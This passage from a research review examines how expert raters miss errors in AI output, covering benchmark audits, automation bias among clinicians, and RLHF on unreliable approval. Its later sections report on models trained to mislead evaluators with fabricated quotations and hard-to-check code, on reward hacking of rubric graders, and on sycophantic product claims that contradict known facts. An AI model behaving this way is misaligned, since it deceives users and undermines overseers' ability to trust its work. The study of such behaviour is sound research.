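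Huang and colleagues had the agents audit one another, and the result was always more accurate than the audited agent had been alone. It made little difference whether a strong agent audited a weak one or the reverse. This gives some support to their conclusion that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill in weighing it does.

A later experiment on AI auditors supports this. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from an AI agent's research on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to inflate the results. An AI auditor with access to the full record of the research scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that falls when an auditor misses errors or flags true claims. The same auditor scored 0.268 when it had only the final report. It could reason just as well, but it couldn't compare the claims with what the agent had done.

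In the DeepFact audits, the experts' judgment still raised accuracy to 80%, from the 73% they would have reached by always accepting the first agent's verdict. It is harder to tell how much their judgment added by the third audit. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 matched 87.2% of the labels in the finished benchmark, but that figure also covers ordinary claims, and the agent's own challenges had influenced the labels.

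The score might also have risen because the experts became more suspicious after learning how many errors they had missed. On a test where 84% of the items are false, suspicion alone raises the score. It can't explain the whole improvement, because rejecting every item would have given 120 correct answers and the experts finished with 130. But the 80% they reached in the first audit was still below the 84% they would have scored by rejecting everything.

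The experts could not have known which items were planted, because Huang and colleagues revealed them only about a month after the audits. They then asked whether the experts agreed with the intended answers, and the experts did in all but one case (99.3%). This is reassuring about the items, although experts will find it easy to agree that something is an error when they have just seen how it was planted.

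The most serious gap is that no group of experts rechecked the claims without an agent. Experts might have caught some of the errors just by looking again, especially if they had been told which claims to recheck. A dispute with an agent draws their attention to particular claims in the same way, whatever the quality of the agent's evidence.

Queen and colleagues inserted 36 errors into a paper that an AI agent had written about predicting the effects of protein mutations, and gave machine-learning researchers one hour to review it. Four reviewers worked unaided with the paper and the code. They found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, so one reviewer found one error and the other three found none. Four others could also question an AI audit agent that had access to the full research record, and they found an average of 3.5 each.

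The comparison is imperfect because the groups were tiny and some of the planted errors misrepresented results in the agent's logs. The unaided reviewers didn't have those logs, so they may have had no way to detect those errors. They reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. Some of the other 20 may have been real faults in the paper, but a developer who took the number of comments as a sign of careful review would have been badly misled. Even with the audit agent, reviewers found only about a tenth of the planted errors.

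An auditor who can't assess the evidence may still accept it because it sounds right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Commenting on an AI's criticism, one scientist admitted having no expertise in the analysis but added that "this critique seems reasonable". The critique may well have been right. But an agent better at making wrong verdicts look reasonable could have persuaded the DeepFact experts to abandon more than four of their 23 correct answers.

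### How few experts, and how much time

Huang and colleagues don't state how many experts labelled the test set. It had 15 reports and each expert labelled three, so there must have been about five experts, probably one for each field. The 60.8% therefore comes from only a handful of PhD students, and a different five might have scored quite differently.

To test whether the improvement depended on a few unusual reports, the researchers repeatedly drew random sets of 15 from the original 15, allowing repeats, and recalculated accuracy each time. The gain from the second audit to the third was 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 7.9. This method treats the reports as independent, but the same person checked three of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

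The time per claim is also uncertain. The project took more than 400 expert-hours, but that total includes the time in-house annotators spent labelling a separate set of 323 claims from computer science reports. If all 400 hours had gone to the test set, the unaided round would have averaged about 25 minutes per claim, so the true average was probably lower.

Even so, the experts may have spent several times as long on each claim as the non-experts in Jain and colleagues' experiment, who took under two and a half minutes. But a hard claim in a deep research report can take hours to resolve, according to Huang and colleagues. In their pilot, people concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse as the session went on.

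Adding more annotators didn't solve the problem in the pilot. A second annotator whose specialty was slightly off the topic often deferred to the first or made the same surface-level judgment, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### What experts notice in answers about their own papers

If specialists miss errors mainly because they don't know the sources well enough, they should do much better at judging answers about their own work. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, tested something close to this. Ten scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience each chose three papers they had written and asked an AI system twelve questions about them.

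The scientists caught many substantive errors. All ten found places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, and eight pointed out that it had missed the main point. One asked what a diffractive optic was and got a fluent definition that listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist pointed out that the list omitted diffraction, which is how such an optic works.

Only one of the ten scientists noticed fabricated citation details before Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave them a list of questions about specific kinds of error. With the list, eight did. The scientists knew enough to judge the science, but even an author has to look up page numbers and journal names to check them. A checklist is an easy way to prompt people to do so, although in this study it also gave the scientists a second look at the answers. The system used Mixtral, an older open model, which probably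 made more obvious mistakes than current models do.

Experts' earlier judgments can look less certain when re-examined. For the ExpertQA dataset, specialists wrote questions and rated AI answers to them. Huang and colleagues took 200 sentences that the specialists had marked as definitely correct or definitely incorrect, and the DeepFact-Eval agent's verdicts differed from the specialists' on 90. The researchers set aside 14 of these that made no checkable claim and gave 30 of the rest to new experts, who saw neither the original label nor the agent's verdict. The new experts agreed with the agent's verdict on 28.

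This result is weaker evidence against the original labels than it seems, because the new experts could use search engines and AI tools and so may have relied on the same evidence as the agent. The researchers also rechecked only the disputed labels. Some disputes were about wording, such as whether it is wrong to say that an in-memory database "does not persist data on disk", though many can do so. Besides the errors in ExpertQA, other researchers have found wrong reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions.

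### When experts disagree about what counts as true

Competent people can apply different standards when checking most real claims, a problem that planted errors avoid. *NewsBench* (2026) asked domain experts to verify claims in AI-written news reports. Their agreement was only 0.39, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about how strict to be, not about the facts. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence justified saying that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council.

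Raters agree more on narrower questions. In *DEER* (2025), two evaluators with a master's degree or equivalent experience checked 100 claims from AI research reports. They only had to decide whether the cited document supported each claim, and their agreement was 0.80 on a similar scale. The experts in DeepFact had a much harder question because they also had to consider the rest of the literature, where later papers may have refuted a claim that matches its source.

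The DeepFact labels also apply to one sentence at a time, so they don't cover what a report leaves out. A test of AI reviewers suggests that omissions may be especially hard to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. The test included no human reviewers, and nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers.

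*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compared several AI-assisted literature reviews. The AI-generated version seemed competent at first, and its most noticeable fault was that it discussed the papers only in general terms. The researchers could correct it in depth because they had read the papers themselves, which is the work a literature review is supposed to save its readers.

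## What time limits do to expert review

The DeepFact experts may have spent many minutes on each claim, but they still accepted at least 28% of the planted errors. Reviewers of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark had about five minutes for each of its 2,500 questions. Other groups have since spent much longer on the same answers and found some of the errors the reviewers missed.

This comparison can't prove that the time limit caused the errors, because no second group of reviewers did the same job with more time. The few studies that varied the time mostly tested doctors and other medical staff, and their results are mixed.

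### Five minutes per question

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers, wrote questions with short, definite answers and explained the reasoning behind each answer. They competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

Several leading models tried each question before any person reviewed it. A free-form question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to get a question past the models, and about 13,000 questions went forward.

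The reviewers had graduate degrees in the fields they reviewed. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose the final questions from those that had done well in the first. The instructions suggested that reviewers spend three to five minutes per question, and they did not have to verify the full rationale if that would take more than five.

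The organisers had a practical reason for this rule. Reviewing 13,000 questions once takes about 1,080 hours at five minutes each, but 13,000 hours at an hour each. Five minutes is also enough to see whether a question is clear and specialised and has a single answer. But the author may have needed days to work out that answer, and the reviewer often had to take it on trust.

One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule, a small sealed glass container of medicine, can be used after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour, and the rationale cites a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, read the same standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, not ampoules. An independent expert agreed that the right answer is to use the ampoule immediately. FutureHouse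 also found a slide presentation that could easily lead a reader to think the one-hour limit covers ampoules. A reviewer who searched for five minutes might well have found the slides, seen that they matched the answer and approved the question.

### What the audits counted

In July 2025, FutureHouse published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*, an audit that used human experts and FutureHouse's own AI research tools. The audit found that published, peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

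The benchmark's makers then had experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues report that these experts disagreed with about 18% of the reference answers. They report a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public question set.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

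| Audit | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | A single expert disagrees | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole public set | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
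| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | The question needed revision | 46% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | The auditors could not settle whether it was valid | 28% |

Much of the apparent dispute between FutureHouse and the benchmark's makers comes from how many dissenting experts it takes to flag a question. If one is enough, the makers' figure rises from 18% to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range. Neither rule is clearly right, because a lone dissenter may be the only person who found the relevant paper or may have misread the question. Some of the remaining gap could come from the different sets of questions, since FutureHouse did not include health as a separate subject and left out questions with images.

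A question can need revision even though a model that gives the reference answer deserves full marks, so the last two rows together do not show that 73% of the benchmark is wrong. Zhai and colleagues examined the question, the answer and the rationale separately. Their 19 types of defect include ambiguous wording, missing assumptions and notation errors as well as wrong answers, and ten concern only the rationale.

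The uncertain group partly reflects the auditors' limits. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answer reliably. In other subjects, they usually left doubtful questions unresolved. An item could be uncertain because specialists disagreed about it or because the auditors lacked the knowledge it required.

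The change in model scores suggests how many defects mattered. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark than on the original. On questions where the original problem or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those questions account for the whole improvement, they make up between 18% and 33% of the benchmark. This estimate is rough because some of the improvement may come from changes in which questions were counted.

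Using models to help revise a benchmark also risks circularity. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and treated disagreement with the reference answer as a sign of possible error. Models could also propose repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. If those experts sometimes accepted a model's convincing wrong answer, the revised benchmark would reward models for making the same mistake.

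### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

The time limit can explain why reviewers missed wrong reference answers, but there were so many because of how the organisers selected questions. They kept the questions that models failed, and a model that solves a problem correctly still fails if the reference answer is wrong. As a result, they kept nearly all the questions with wrong answers and discarded most of the sound ones.

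Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer, and that models failed all of those. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, or 27%, would have wrong reference answers. The true share could be quite different, because the 5% is invented and the 70,000 attempts include reworked versions of the same question. But a modest error rate among question writers can easily become a large one among the questions that reach reviewers.

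More generally, let $e$ be the share of submitted questions with wrong answers and $f$ the share of sound questions that the models fail. If models fail every question with a wrong answer, the share of surviving questions with wrong answers is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)f}$$

As models improve, $f$ falls and this share rises. If $e$ stays at 5%, the share is about 21% when models fail 20% of sound questions and 51% when they fail 5%. A benchmark built now from questions that the best models can't answer therefore needs more careful reviewers than Humanity's Last Exam did.

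The formula slightly overstates the effect because models sometimes make the same mistake as the author. Those questions are dropped from the benchmark, since the models appear to have answered them correctly. The wrong answers that remain are mainly those where the models disagreed with the author, and the gains of 30 to 40 points in HLE-Verified suggest that the models were often right.

FutureHouse also says the incentive to stump models encouraged trick questions. One asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson. They predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. Published lists of the noble gases in terrestrial matter don't include it. A chemist could spend an hour on this question and still not know what answer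 its author would accept.

These explanations are hard to separate using the audits alone. Reviewers with more time would probably have caught the ampoule question, but better rules for writing questions might have helped more with the oganesson question.

### What the scores mean now

Phan and colleagues report that the best model scored 8% on the full set when the benchmark came out in early 2025. Wrong reference answers hardly affected how people read that result, because the models still had so many sound questions to solve.

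Errors in the reference answers matter much more at current scores. In tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, Claude Fable 5 answered 55.5% of the 2,158 text-only questions correctly and missed 44.5%. If 15.4% of the reference answers are wrong and the model was marked wrong on all of them, more than a third of its apparent failures are errors in the benchmark. The 15.4% measures disagreement, so some of those answers may be right. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

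The original makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with this set in its index of model ability. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. The models had no tools in this test (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning but 58% and 50% on knowledge. Questions about obscure facts may be harder to answer without a search engine. Reviewers also have more trouble checking obscure facts than calculations, so some of the gap could come from wrong reference answers that survived the refinement. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

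### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

To test whether time pressure itself makes experts worse at judging AI output, researchers have to vary the time allowed and keep the task the same. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) did this in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, with 28 volunteers from their professional network who were pathologists, trainee pathologists or other pathology staff.

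The participants looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Pathologists do this routinely because some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. They usually do it by eye and often disagree. Each participant judged the images alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was real and was accurate on about half of the images, but it made many errors on the rest.

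| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reliance on AI | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct judgments overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

The participants were a little less accurate with the countdown, but the evidence that the countdown caused this is weak. Without AI, the difference was just significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), which tests only for a decline. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. When Rosbach and colleagues analysed the sessions with and without AI together, time pressure had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.19).

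The clearest effect was on reliance, which the study measured as

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{AI}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

A reliance score of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Under the countdown, average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

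But some of this movement may have nothing to do with AI. People often give different numbers when they estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, and the formula counts any such change as reliance. If a countdown makes estimates more erratic, it could raise the score even when people trust the AI no more than before. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how large this effect is.

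For the last row of the table, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. These cases were evenly split, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, the study could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction, but it gives no sign that extra time protected people from the AI's mistakes.

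In another 29 judgments, the AI's advice corrected a participant's error. So although AI reduced the average error, moving an estimate across the 25% threshold on its advice did slightly more harm than good. An error of a few percentage points matters little in a sample with 70% tumour cells but can change the decision in one with 24%.

Rosbach and colleagues also report that the overturned judgments were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. They take this as a sign that time pressure made the errors more severe. But each average comes from 19 judgments that varied widely, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

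In a second analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that the AI's number influenced participants' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, and that its influence grew under the countdown. More experienced participants relied on the AI's number less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on its number more.

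Giving the AI's number this much weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that when advice is independent and well meant, it is generally rational to move one's own estimate about halfway towards it, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. But a rater needs to give the AI less weight when it is wrong. A countdown leaves little time to check whether it is wrong, but the equal number of overturned judgments suggests that the participants without a countdown weren't catching its errors either.

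### When more time does not help

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), by the same team, found an effect in the opposite direction. It used the pathology task to study false confirmation, where a wrong AI estimate supports a person's own wrong estimate. Participants aligned more closely with the AI when it repeated their mistake, but time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency. Perhaps people with more time use it to find reasons for what they already believe.

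Earlier studies of automated advice also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. A person in a hurry can save time by accepting the advice or by ignoring it and going with a first impression, and which is quicker depends on the task.

Experiments on medical diagnosis help explain when time matters, although they did not involve AI. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, AlQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) asked 42 trainee doctors to diagnose written cases and told some of them they were falling behind schedule. These doctors got 33% of the diagnoses right, compared with 51% for the others.

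Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) found no such benefit from slowing down in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*. They told one group of trainee doctors to diagnose cases as quickly as possible and another to be careful and thorough. The careful group averaged 89 seconds per case and the quick group 69, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 45% and 44.5%. The study changed the instructions, not the time available, and the 20-second difference between the groups is small. In the other experiment, the stress of being behind schedule may also have reduced the doctors' accuracy, apart from any loss of thinking time.

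In both experiments, the doctors had only the written case. If they didn't know the disease, thinking longer would not have taught them about it. A rater who can look up a cited trial or run a program can use extra time to gather new information, if they look in the right place. None of these experiments tested that directly. Their tasks took seconds or minutes, while a rater judging a literature review may need hours, and no participant had to resist a well-written argument for a wrong answer.

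### Doctors reviewing AI-written answers

Studies that come closer to the work of an expert rater have not varied how long reviewers had, so they can show that doctors miss errors in AI output but not whether more time would have helped.

Many doctors already answer patients' messages by editing or sending drafts written by AI. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), 20 primary care doctors did this with simulated messages. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Depending on the draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged.

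An unedited message is stronger evidence of a missed error than a low rating would be, because the doctor was willing to send it to a patient. But there were only 20 doctors, and the patients weren't real. The doctors might have been more careful if a mistake could have hurt someone.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases with advice from a language model. For one group, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given correct advice.

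The trial shows that wrong AI advice lowered doctors' scores compared with correct AI advice, even though the doctors had training in AI and about twelve minutes per case. It doesn't show whether wrong advice made them worse than they would have been alone, because both groups had AI advice. It also doesn't show whether twelve minutes was too short, because both groups had the same limit.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria for a good response to each. In one experiment, physicians wrote responses, some from scratch and some with responses from OpenAI's models to work from. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, then scored all the responses against the physicians' criteria.

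Physicians who started from responses by autumn 2024 models improved on them. Those who started from responses by April 2025 models did not, and they lowered the score about as often as they raised it. Physicians who wrote from scratch scored well below both sets of models.

The experiment doesn't show that physicians can no longer find anything wrong with a good model's answers. A response earns points for each criterion it meets, which favours long answers that cover many possibilities. A physician who cuts an answer down to what the patient needs may lower its score, even if the cut also removes a dangerous sentence that the criteria never mentioned. The physicians were also asked to write the best response they could, not to search for planted errors, so their scores don't measure how many errors they noticed.

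OpenAI didn't vary the time in this experiment either. A longer session might have restored the physicians' advantage if they failed to improve the newer answers because they were rushed, but not if those answers already drew on more knowledge than the physicians could gather in an afternoon.

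## What training on unreliable approval does to a model

If raters give high scores to wrong but convincing answers, RLHF trains the model to write more of them. Approval then rises while accuracy stays the same or falls.

The best-known experiment on this with human evaluators found that pattern. A later attempt to reproduce part of it traced much of the result to the original training setup, and the two teams still disagree about what the experiment shows.

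### How training amplifies a bias in the labels

RLHF usually pushes a model towards high scores while penalising it for drifting far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result about where this trade-off ends up if training works perfectly:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ before training, and $\pi_\beta(y)$ is the probability afterwards. The reward model's score for the answer is $r(y)$, $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

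Suppose that a model gets a question wrong 30% of the time, and that raters prefer its wrong answer to its right one in 60% of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer then scores about 0.41 higher, and each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1.5. Stronger training, meaning a larger $\beta$, therefore amplifies the raters' slight bias. The model gets the question wrong 39% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 76% when it is 5, and 96% when it is 10.

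The same process helps when raters tend to favour the right answer. If they prefer it in 60% of comparisons, a $\beta$ of 5 cuts the error rate from 30% to about 5%, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. A developer's questions will normally include some where raters favour the right answer and some where they favour the wrong one. Training improves the model on the first kind and makes it worse on the second, but its scores go up on both.

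Real answers vary more than this. Shapira and colleagues show that a few wrong answers with extremely high scores can make strong training push the model toward wrong answers, even if right answers score higher on average. They also show that training has little to amplify if the model almost never gives the wrong answer before training.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger pool made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. No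 people judged these responses, so the test doesn't show whether a rater would have caught the mistake.

### An experiment with evaluators who had three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the results. In the first task, the model answered questions about long stories and articles from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it solved programming problems from the APPS benchmark, where a program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test, an average of 34 per problem.

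For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from verdicts that people had given, without a time limit, on similar arguments. The other learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public enter their own prompts and choose between two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot, their evaluators had mostly written a few simple tests for each program, 2.4 on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward matched the evaluators' later verdicts about as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

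Thirty-five people from the freelance website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the story answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had hired more people for each task but dropped those who were careless or inaccurate in training. None of the 45 was a specialist checking work in their own field, though those judging programs came closest.

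Story evaluators had three minutes per answer, with the full text in front of them. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, so someone reading at an ordinary 250 words a minute could finish about a fifth of one in that time. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

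| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, evaluators went from slightly better than chance to worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, about 100 per row, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

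Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three experiments, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. With only ten programmers, the last result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators didn't get lazier, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

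As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. These models became more accurate, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less. This supports the view that the flawed rewards, rather than RLHF itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

### What the misleading answers and programs looked like

Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. On a question about money and open-access journals, the original model defended the wrong answer with general reasoning, while the trained model added quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. An evaluator accepted the trained model's answer because of the "statement and statistics".

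The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. In one case, the original model's argument supported answer A at the start and B at the end, which revealed the mistake. The trained model's argument supported one wrong answer throughout. Its arguments could still contain errors of cause and effect, but these were harder to spot.

After training, the faulty programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic. They also lacked the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

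For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. An evaluator rejected the better program because its clear layout made a missing condition easy to see. The evaluator couldn't follow the worse program, so they wrote three tests instead, and it passed all three. Training had rewarded programs that pass easy tests, and people wrote easy tests when they couldn't read the code.

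### What the replication found

To build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first reran the story experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. As in the original experiment, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team's starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

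This led them to examine the code, where they found two problems. The first was that, during training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. Without that information, a model can do little except guess a letter and argue for it well.

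The second problem was that the reward models were not given the story. They scored an answer from the question, the two options and the argument, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The original paper lists these inputs in an appendix table but doesn't discuss the omission, and it calls its training standard.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose along with reward, to about 70%. In the original setup, it had ended at about 50%, no better than guessing. They give the new setup's starting accuracy as 49% in one place and 36% in another, perhaps because early in training the model often failed to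 finish its answers.

They also tried the new model and instructions with the cut stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose, and they count this as the end of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score should measure. If reward hacking requires accuracy to fall, the original result depended partly on the older model or the prompts. But the original claim was only that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy. To find out whether the new model's arguments had become more misleading, someone would have to show them to people.

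Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, retrain the story model with the other reward model, which had the same blind spot, or retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

### What survives on each side

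The original researchers replied that they had made the rewards flawed on purpose to imitate flawed supervision, since a person with little time can't check a long text either. They said they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly, and that many developers outside the largest companies have to cut long texts in training. They acknowledged that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

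A reward model that doesn't have the story is somewhat like a hurried rater who never finishes checking an answer. The real evaluators did better, because they had the text and in three minutes correctly judged 57% to 59% of the original model's answers. In the earlier research that the reply cites, judges who couldn't read the whole text had other help, such as a tool that confirmed which quotations were real.

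The reply gives a weaker justification for showing the model so little of the story. A rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold evidence from the model, and a developer would normally treat the missing evidence as a bug. A similar situation can arise at the limit of what models can do, where a model may be unable to work out the answer and the rater unable to check it. But the experiment can't show how common that is, or how large the effect would be when the model has a fair chance of being right.

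The experiment also differs from the problem of time-limited labels. In the first story setting, the people who supplied the training verdicts had no time limit, and the three-minute limit applied only to the evaluators afterwards. The main fault was in the information available to the reward model.

The human results still hold for the models that people judged. When training rewarded arguments without regard to the evidence, those arguments misled people who had the evidence. The programming result is more useful for expert raters because its evaluators had relevant training and its reward imitated how they checked. The sizes of the story effects, and the claim that they arise from ordinary RLHF, should carry little weight until someone repeats the human study with corrected training.

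### Training a model that has the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving a model the facts stops it from misleading people. In a simulated marketplace, an AI assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only prices. The researchers compared Llama 3 models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

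| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had the correct information but usually contradicted it. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the facts, and the probabilities it assigned to the answers suggested that it could still tell which claims were true. RLHF had mostly weakened the link between those probabilities and what the model told customers.

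The experiment used a small model in an artificial shop, and the training rewarded customer satisfaction before customers could discover that the product was wrong. A physician judging treatment advice before the outcome is known is in a similar position but, unlike these customers, can look at the evidence and has training to interpret it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used medical and scientific questions, which are closer to what expert raters see. An AI grader scored each answer against written criteria, and the model trained on that score. The researchers then compared the grader with a panel of three stronger models. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, though no people judged the trained model's answers.

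With a weak grader, reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met on the medical questions, and by the end it rejected 65%. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion or was only on the right topic. With a strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, so better checking removed much of the problem.

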